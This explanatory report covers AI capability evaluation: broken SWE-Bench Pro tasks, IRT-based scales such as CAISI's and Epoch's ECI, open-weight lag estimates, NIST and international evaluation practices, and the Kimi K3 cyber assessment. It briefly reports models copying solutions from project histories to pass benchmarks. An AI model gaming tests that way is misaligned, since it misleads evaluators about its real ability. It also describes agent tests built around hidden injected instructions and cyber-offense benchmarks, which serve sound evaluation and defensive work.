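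Both had used the same tasks and hidden tests, so their agreement could not show that about 30% of the tasks were broken. People use a SWE-Bench Pro score to measure how well a model does realistic software work. But when the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, the score depends partly on whether the model guesses or remembers the name the original programmers used.

The best published score, 80.3%, means that a model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The lower of OpenAI's two counts is 200 broken tasks, which leaves at most 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. About 30 of the broken tasks have lenient tests, so at least roughly 26 of those it passed must have some other fault, such as a hidden requirement. The model may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the repair, or found the repair during the test. The Decoder's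 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The model's success rate on the other 531 tasks could be anywhere from 73%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed only 56 of the broken ones. Running the same test again would not narrow that range. An evaluator would instead have to publish results for the sound tasks separately and have experienced programmers read a sample of the accepted repairs. OpenAI takes human review further in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the whole answer. Reviewers can accept a good solution that the task's author never thought of, but they are slower and more expensive than automated tests.

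## Common scales for results from different tests

Few models have taken exactly the same tests. Evaluators stop running saturated benchmarks, developers withdraw old models before new benchmarks appear, and institutes keep some tests private. Item response theory can still place the models on one scale. Educational testers developed it for students who sit different examinations. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

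CAISI (2026) used this approach to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026. CAISI chose the simplest version, in which the logarithm of the odds of success is the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, $\theta_m-b_i$. NIST's mixed model has the same equation.

CAISI converts ability into points, so that 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. If models A and B have $R_A$ and $R_B$ points, their odds on any one item are related by

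$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B}=10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}.$$

A model that solves 30% of a set of equally difficult tasks has odds of 3 to 7 on each task. A 400-point gain raises the odds to 30 to 7, so the model would solve about 81%.

Percentages usually change less than this on real benchmarks, which mix easy and hard tasks. CAISI gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a benchmark's tasks were all equally difficult and V4 Pro scored 46%, that gap would put GPT-5.5 at 92%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46%, but GPT-5.5 scored only 79%. Some puzzles were probably too hard for both models, and the points also reflect results in four other subjects.

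### Linking two tests

Suppose model X solves half the tasks in test 1 and model Z solves half the tasks in test 2, and the tasks within each test are equally difficult. These equal scores don't show which model is better, because test 2 may be much harder.

Now suppose model Y takes both tests and solves 70% of test 1 and 30% of test 2. Y's odds on test 1 are 2.33 times X's, which puts Y 147 points above X. Z's odds on test 2 are 2.33 times Y's, which puts Z 147 points above Y and 294 above X. The equation also predicts that X would solve about 16% of test 2, which X never took.

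Tasks that appear in both tests could provide the link instead, since X and Z would both have attempted them. With AI models, a shared model is often easier to arrange than shared tasks, because an evaluator can run an old model on a new test as long as the model is still available.

The links only establish differences. Adding 100 points to every model's score and every item's difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero point.

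### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score $s$ on a benchmark depends on the model's ability $C_m$, the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability:

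$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha_b(C_m-D_b).$$

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. An ECI point therefore does not multiply the odds by a fixed factor, as a point on CAISI's scale does. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and by about two on WeirdML.

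The starting point and unit of the index are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It then estimates every other model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, and gives each model a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

CAISI runs its own tests with a common agent scaffold and token budgets. The ECI also draws on independent leaderboards and developers' reports, so it covers many more models. However, differences between test protocols affect its scores, as well as differences between models.

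Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's ECI can change even when nobody has retested it. If results from new models suggest that a benchmark is harder than previously estimated, older models that did well on it move up. GPT-5 mini's ECI was 142.0 in an early Epoch AI table and 145.6 in May 2026. The May table gives one value for all of a model's reasoning settings, so a change in how Epoch AI pooled them may explain part of the rise.

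Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 3.6-point shift in GPT-5 mini's score from re-estimation is equivalent to about three months of progress. ECI values are therefore best compared within the same edition.

### When the assumptions fail

The simple equation assumes that one main ability explains success on every item. Suppose model P solves 80% of coding tasks and 20% of mathematics tasks, model Q solves half of each, and all the tasks are equally difficult. If the test has as many coding tasks as mathematics tasks, P and Q get the same score, and the scale wrongly predicts that P will solve half the coding tasks. If three quarters of the tasks are coding, P scores more than 100 points higher than Q. CAISI reasonably gives each subject equal weight, but a different weighting could change the models' ranking.

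Evaluators can fit a separate scale for each subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did this for an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its cyber ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cyber, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each is scaled to rise at the same pace as the general index. The indices therefore can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at coding.

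Each item's difficulty also has to be the same for every model and stay the same over time. Contamination violates this because a leaked item is easier for the models that trained on it. If leaks raise a model's score from 50% to 70%, it gains 147 points without any gain in ability. Corrected answer keys and new prompts change difficulties too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On that benchmark, a fall from 95% to 90% would mean a loss of 130 points, because it roughly halves the odds of a correct answer.

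Finally, the tests need enough overlap. If each test in the example with X, Y and Z had only 20 tasks, chance in Y's results alone would give the 294-point gap between X and Z a margin of about 235 points either way. Overlap was weak in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed the model on CAISI's cyber scale using a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider interval than the other models. Anthropic's own version of the ECI is built largely on internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, too few results connect these to public benchmarks for Anthropic's values to be comparable with Epoch AI's.

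### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators have published very different estimates of how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models, which are available only through services their developers control. Governments care about the size of this gap because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

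| Estimate | Domain | Open-weight models | Budget | From scores to months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best one available on each day from January to May | Varies with the source of the score | Time since the leading model was not significantly better | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5 million tokens per attempt at short tasks, 100 million per simulated attack | Release date of a closed model with similar results | 4 to 7 months |
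| CAISI, May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5 or 1 million weighted tokens for agent tasks | Release date of a US model with similar ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Cyber, software, science and knowledge, mathematics | Kimi K2 Thinking | As in CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek report | None | No figure in months |

Epoch AI found the best open-weight model for each day and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It treated the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Under the 5% rule, noisier scores shorten the measured lag because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better.

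AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models directly, without a common scale. On 70 short tasks with five attempts each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In *The Last Ones*, the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, but V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model. The headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

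AISI also says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it did not tune prompts or tools for them. A larger token budget seems to make little difference to the comparison. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

CAISI used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate the models' abilities, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a fault in how it ran the model is unlikely. CAISI's token budgets cannot be compared directly with AISI's because CAISI counts output tokens in full but steeply discounts input tokens.

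The report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model from November 2025, gives only percentages, but they show how much the lag varies by subject. CAISI found that the model scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly above the 91.8% scored by GPT-5, which was only three months old. On Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, compared with 46.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 73.5% for GPT-5. It also trailed both models in software repair. Opus 4 dates from May 2025, so Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five months behind on Cybench and software repair, but roughly level with the leading models of the time in mathematics.

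### The same ability, four months or eight

Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight differ mostly because the two organizations count differently. Epoch AI's May table gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, 151.6 points, just above GPT-5's 150. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the same month, level with GPT-5. The two scales therefore give roughly similar ratings to the best open-weight models of that spring.

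CAISI counted the lag from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, while Epoch AI counts from the last day on which a model of about that level still led. If GPT-5 led until Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, an equally good open-weight model released in late April 2026 was more than eight months behind by CAISI's method and five months behind by Epoch AI's. The 5% rule shortens Epoch AI's figure further. Averaging lengthens it, because Epoch AI includes every day, even in the weeks when no new open-weight model appears and the lag grows, while CAISI and AISI count only up to the open-weight model's release.

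Epoch AI also reports an average gap of eight ECI points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Four, six and seven months are all defensible summaries of Epoch AI's data, so a gap given in months is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

CAISI also compares Chinese models with US ones, rather than open-weight models with closed ones. This currently makes little difference. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 benchmarks, got almost the same results for the period since mid-2024 when it included only Chinese open-weight models.

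The cyber estimates are also compatible. AISI and CAISI used different tasks, and both found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6, except in AISI's simulated attacks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, which Lyptus Research estimated from the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. That is longer than Epoch AI's general figure in May, but it covers a later model and only one domain.

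### Where the evaluators really disagree

Some estimates conflict even when they concern the same model and count months the same way, because the evaluators disagree about how capable the model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a combined score from the company Artificial Analysis and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months before it. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. Similarly, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old.

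The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of this. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two with non-public items. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified (74% to 79%), but by 16 on PortBench (44% to 60%), CAISI's private test of translating programs into other languages. The LessWrong analysis found the same pattern more widely: open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may train harder for public tests, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the private tests also measure different skills. A fairer check would be to write new items in the style of a public benchmark and see whether open-weight models lose more points on them than closed models do.

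The private results may also be biased. Evaluators who want to keep their test items away from a Chinese developer often use other hosting companies, and a faulty host would make the open-weight model look worse. This can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI hosted the model itself.

One commenter on the LessWrong analysis noted that CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with an official score of about 69%, and GPT-5.5 79% instead of 85%. Someone objected in reply that CAISI's scores were hard to combine with the others because the settings differed. CAISI says it averages the tasks differently from the official method, and that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. These differences do not undermine comparisons within CAISI's own table, but setting its 46% for V4 Pro beside the official 69% for Opus 4.6 would exaggerate the gap by six points.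 Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench, so they cannot verify part of the eight-month estimate.

All the table's estimates of lag in months rely on public release dates. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that this makes Chinese developers look less far behind than they are, because US companies often test their models for months before release while Chinese companies keep improving theirs. Release dates are suitable for comparing what the public can use, but they understate the lag in what developers can build.

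AISI wants to know how long defenders have before today's best cyber abilities become available without safeguards, but its figure of four to seven months measures how old the closed models were when GLM-5.2 matched them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict when open-weight models will repeat them. If open-weight models take a year to do so, the lag measured from those two models will be a year, even though GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the models it matched.

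## Shared practices and joint tests between institutes

The institutes that estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones chose their own tasks, token budgets and ways of calculating the lag in months. Governments are trying to reduce such differences by agreeing on written practices and running tests together. Written practices can make evaluators' choices more alike, but evaluators must run a joint test to find out how closely their results then agree.

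### NIST AI 800-2

In January 2026 CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers tests that software marks without a person judging each answer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary, voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's three parts practice by practice.

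In the first part, the evaluator defines the objective and selects benchmarks that suit it. For a high-stakes risk assessment, the objective may be to measure a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average. The evaluator also considers whether benchmark items may have leaked into training data.

In the second part, the evaluator designs the protocol, runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs. NIST gives four principles for the protocol: scores should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, costs should stay under control, and the evaluator should optimise performance where the objective calls for it. These principles can conflict. For example, tuning the prompt for each model costs more and makes the models' conditions less alike, so the evaluator has to use the objective to decide which principle matters most.

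In the third part, the evaluator calculates the uncertainty, shares details and data, and limits claims to what the results support. NIST distinguishes chance variation in a model's replies from variation due to the choice of test items. It also warns that a margin of error may leave out the effects of the prompt format or the task environment. Evaluators should consider publishing item-level results as well as averages, and NIST describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

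If evaluators A and B had followed the draft, both would have published their settings and margins of error, and perhaps their results on each item. An outsider might then have been able to trace the seven-point gap to 14 items and a difference in set-up. But following the draft would not necessarily have narrowed the gap, because each evaluator would still have designed the protocol for its own objective, and A could have switched the safeguards off while B left them on.

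NIST accepted comments on its January draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version since. The international network's July 2026 guide still links to the draft. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, but some organisations have released their own.

The Princeton researchers object that the draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and includes too little about whether it succeeds reliably. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks.

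Suppose two agents each solve 70% of 200 tasks. The first solves the same 140 tasks every time, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each task. They look the same in a single run, but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks to give to a person. Running each task five times, as the Princeton researchers did, would show the difference. The first agent would succeed all five times on 140 tasks, and the second on only about 34.

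The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated faults. The case for this is strong when an agent will act without supervision. When a person checks every answer, an evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more from adding test items than from repeating runs. The Princeton researchers similarly note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

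In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups say that tests in fields such as housing, lending and employment should check whether a model discriminates by race or another protected characteristic. They also want NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields, because existing ones were not designed to detect such discrimination.

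The objection also matters for consistency, because two evaluators could agree exactly on how well a model answers questions about housing without noticing that it steers buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods. NIST does not seem to have replied publicly to either letter, though it could answer that the draft is mainly about capabilities.

When NFHA tested models that recommend homes, it also identified a risk to repeatability. If a developer withdraws the model that an evaluator uses as a grader, nobody can grade new answers the same way. NFHA wants evaluators to plan for a replacement.

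### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its July 2026 guide to automated evaluation, the first best-practice document it has completed, builds on AI 800-2, so the two do not independently support the same practices. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the preliminary consensus behind the network's work reflects many of CAISI's efforts.

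The guide is more specific than AI 800-2 about what third-party evaluators should do, especially on elicitation. It tells evaluators to number each version of an evaluation, keep the grader's logs as well as the model's, and label each log as a trial run or a final one. It also recommends preregistration, though only in the glossary and not among its main steps. Preregistration means getting the experiments and a draft report approved before work on the new model begins. This would make it harder for an evaluator to choose, say, a rule for counting cheating after seeing which score it produces.

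The network left several topics out of the guide: tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and advice on building new evaluations and interpreting results. Leaving out agents is a serious gap for institutes that assess hacking, because the scaffold and token budget can change those scores so much. Guidance on interpretation would also help, since two institutes could follow every step, get the same scores and still disagree about whether a model is four or eight months behind.

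### Questions left open in San Diego and Seoul

CAISI hosted a meeting of the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed on eight general points, including clear objectives, transparent methods and attention to different languages and cultures. Their discussions with industry also left five questions open. Members had published papers on three of these questions by the time they met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises those papers.

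| Question from San Diego | Proposal by the Seoul meeting |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited? | France: identify the decision that the results could change, then begin with light tests |
| What should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that could enable misuse or contaminate tests |
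| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems as well as models? | Singapore: build realistic environments and combine rules, language models and people for marking |

If a template required every report to state the token budget and the model's host, readers could at least see when two scores came from different conditions. A flexible template would suit more kinds of test, but evaluators could leave out the setting that explains why two scores differ.

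The French proposal is sensible for an institute with little time, but it could lead institutes to test some models more thoroughly than others. A model that passed only the light test might then look safer than one that went through the full set. The network's guide still leaves open whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources count as good practice. The difficulties of testing agents also came up in Seoul, and the network plans to give them particular attention in its next guidance.

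### How an interlaboratory comparison works

Laboratories in other fields check whether their measurements agree by running an interlaboratory comparison. An organiser sends each laboratory the same material and written procedure, and each laboratory measures the material several times. The organiser then separates the variation within laboratories from the variation between them. For an AI model, the organiser would fix the exact model version, the test items and the written protocol, and each evaluator would run the test with its own staff and equipment.

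Suppose four evaluators report scores of 61, 66, 70 and 71. Each score is the average of four runs, and repeated runs by the same evaluator have a standard deviation of 2 points. If $s_r^2$ is the variance between one evaluator's runs, $s_{\bar{x}}^2$ the variance of the reported averages and $k$ the number of runs behind each average, the variance due to differences between evaluators is

$$s_L^2=s_{\bar{x}}^2-\frac{s_r^2}{k}.$$

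The four scores have a mean of 67 and differ from the mean by −6, −1, 3 and 4. The squares of these differences add up to 62, which gives a variance of $62/3$, or 20.7. Chance in the runs accounts for $2^2/4=1$ of this, so 19.7 comes from differences between evaluators.

The reproducibility variance describes how much single runs by different evaluators would vary. It is the sum of the two parts:

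$$s_R^2=s_L^2+s_r^2=19.7+4=23.7.$$

Differences between evaluators therefore account for $19.7/23.7$, or about 83%, of the reproducibility variance. Two runs by the same evaluator would usually fall within about 5.5 points of each other, but runs by different evaluators could easily differ by 13. A seven-point gap would be surprising only if the same evaluator did both runs.

If each evaluator did 100 runs instead of four, the expected standard deviation of their averages would fall only from 4.5 points to 4.4. To agree more closely, they would have to find out what they were doing differently.

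The 83% is uncertain because it is based on only four evaluators. If their true averages follow a bell curve and the run-to-run standard deviation is 2, a 95% interval for the share runs from about 58% to 99%. The calculation also doesn't show which evaluator is right. The evaluator that reported 61 may be the only one whose grader works properly, and a mistake in the shared items would affect all four.

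### The agent exercise of July 2025

The network has published three joint tests. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, an agent exercise from July 2025. Every current member except the United States took part, although the exercise used a version of the Cybench hacking test that CAISI, the US institute, had created. The network was more interested in learning how to test agents than in the scores.

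Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained hidden instructions or private data. Human annotators and two other language models judged whether the agents had acted safely. On average, the agents passed about 46% (Model A) and 23% (Model B) of the tasks.

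The model graders often disagreed with the human graders. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, people counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some model graders passed it.

The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity part, working with the EU AI Office and Australia. They tested two open models, E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 easier tasks of Intercode. The standard set-up had a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

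| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% of its value; no significant effect on Model F |
| Extra reasoning instructions or a worked example in the prompt | Scores up to 6 points lower on Intercode, but no significant effect overall |
| Python or command-line tools removed | Slightly lower success, but no significant effect overall |
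| Token budget doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The cyber results support this only for changes to temperature in Model E. (UK AISI's summary names Model F, but the data in the full report show the decline in Model E.) However, the exercise had limited statistical power, so a statistically insignificant drop of six points, nearly as large as the gap between A and B, could still be real.

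Model F was less sensitive to temperature than Model E. Seah and colleagues suggest this may be because Model F's next token was sampled from only the 64 most likely, with a further limit on unlikely ones, whereas Model E had neither restriction. Evaluators who report the same temperature may therefore allow a model very different amounts of randomness if their other sampling settings differ.

Without the Python tool, the agents found other ways to run Python, but token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tighter token limit, removing the tool might have lowered their scores much more.

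Some faults would have affected every institute. One Intercode prompt misnamed the file `encrypt.py` as `encrypt.txt`, which directly caused four of the ten attempts examined to fail.

The exercise was not an interlaboratory comparison of the kind described above. In Singapore's part, one institute ran the main tests and the others marked the results, so the exercise could show disagreements about marking but not differences between test set-ups. In the cyber part, several institutes ran models, but each then varied different settings. The statistical analysis included terms for the model, benchmark, task, prompt, tools, temperature and number of tokens, but none for the institute. The institutes may already have some of the data needed to estimate the effect of the institute, because they first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent.

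No estimate like the 83% appears to have been published for an AI exercise. Hardy and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the reliability of agent benchmarks, but across different scaffolds rather than different evaluators.

One obstacle is that few institutes run the models themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined members' roles in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from marking answers to writing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluation requires being able to run and repeat tests, as well as having a say in their design. An interlaboratory comparison requires the same, so giving more institutes computing power and access to models would also improve the estimate.

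### Singapore and Korea run the same scenarios

A later study by two members comes closer to an interlaboratory comparison. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether agents mishandle private data during ordinary office work. In one scenario, an agent must send a contractor a meeting summary without revealing that its company is considering legal action against the contractor.

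The Singaporean and Korean institutes each contributed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 with the same three agents, ten times each. They used the same grading model and criteria but built their testing software separately. Singapore used its own program, while Korea used one based on Inspect. The tools, how the agent spoke to a simulated user and the limits on each run also differed. The institutes kept these differences to see whether they would affect the findings.

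The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

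In five of the six pairs of results, the two institutes' figures are within five points of each other, which is encouraging for software that two teams built separately. In the other pair, they differ by 23 points. With 60 runs at each institute, chance would produce a gap that large in any one pair no more than about 1% of the time, although it is more likely to produce one somewhere among six pairs. Nearly all of the gap comes from differences in how often Agent B completed the tasks correctly, since both institutes found the agent fully safe in at least 98% of these runs.

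The institutes also disagreed about which agent was best at completing Korea's scenarios. Singapore put Agent B first, with 93.5% of correctness criteria met, while Korea put Agent A first with 90.2% and gave Agent B 84.5%.

Part of the disagreement came from unfinished runs. Singapore excluded 17 runs of Korea's scenarios from its scores because they had reached the step limit, while none of Korea's runs were cut off. Agent C was fully correct in 65.4% of Singapore's remaining runs of these scenarios and 50.0% of Korea's. If Singapore had counted its eight unfinished runs of Agent C as failures, its figure would have been 56.7%, and the gap would have shrunk from 15 points to 7.

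Baek and colleagues conclude from the results that it is difficult to reproduce findings with independently built software. They do not separate variation between institutes from variation between runs, and two institutes would be too few for a useful estimate. They could still look for the cause of the largest gap by swapping one component at a time, for example by running Singapore's agent loop with Korea's tools.

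### The European requirement and the American procurement agreement

Evaluators in the European Union may have to show that their results are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires this of model evaluations. A result is internally valid if the score reflects the ability under test and not a flaw in the procedure, and externally valid if it holds outside the test.

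In the four-evaluator example, the standard deviation depends on what reproducibility means. A developer that only reran its own test would report 2 points. If outside evaluators rebuilt the test from its written protocol, the figure for a single run would be nearly 5 points. A regulator comparing evaluations from different developers needs the larger figure.

The United States is making AI evaluations for federal buyers more consistent by having agencies share the work. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, describes an agreement between NIST and GSA, which runs the USAi platform, to evaluate AI models before agencies adopt them. NIST's CAISI will select benchmarks, interpret their results and test models in real federal workflows. It will also work with GSA on guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use for their own AI tools.

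GSA expects the partnership to prevent duplicated effort and lower costs. Agencies that rely on the same evaluation will have consistent scores only because they share one evaluator's result, so they will have no second result to check for that evaluator's mistakes. An agency could guard against this cheaply by rerunning a small sample of the items with its own set-up before a large purchase.

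## How national institutes evaluate new models quickly

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Governments therefore had at most eleven days to find out how well it could attack computer systems before the weights became public. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their findings on 23 July, a week after the release.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

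The institutes relied on two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. In each task, the model receives a known flaw and tries to develop a working attack from it. The second test was *The Last Ones*, the simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI had already used with other models. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and the model starts with access to the network. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

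The institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, which previously had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
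| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | None reported | 7 of 10 and 6 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without fully completing any task because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, ExploitBench grades 16 separate capabilities. If all 16 counted equally, a model that showed five of them on every task would score 31% without completing any. Anyone who mistook the 32% for a success rate would think Kimi K3 had built about 13 full attacks instead of none.

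The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison is therefore a reasonable measure of underlying ability, but it doesn't show which model would help an ordinary customer most. The public versions of the US models have their safeguards on, so a customer with bad intentions might get more help from Kimi K3 despite its lower scores.

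The comparison is also hard for outsiders to check. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading US models are unnamed. Another evaluator could run ExploitBench on Kimi K3 and see whether the score was near 32%, but wouldn't know which models should average 76%.

### What one success in ten shows

The single completed attempt attracted attention because only four models had completed the network before, all of them closed. It says little about how often Kimi K3 would succeed. Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success. The usual exact method takes as its lower limit the value of $p$ at which one or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time, and as its upper limit the value at which one or none would:

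$$1-(1-p_L)^{10}=0.025,\qquad (1-p_U)^{10}+10\,p_U(1-p_U)^{9}=0.025.$$

The solutions are about 0.3% and 45%. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether Kimi K3 would complete the network once in several hundred attempts or almost every other time.

Chance could also have changed the main result. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, a second institute that repeated the ten-attempt test perfectly would have had about a 35% chance of seeing no successes and reporting that the model could not complete the network.

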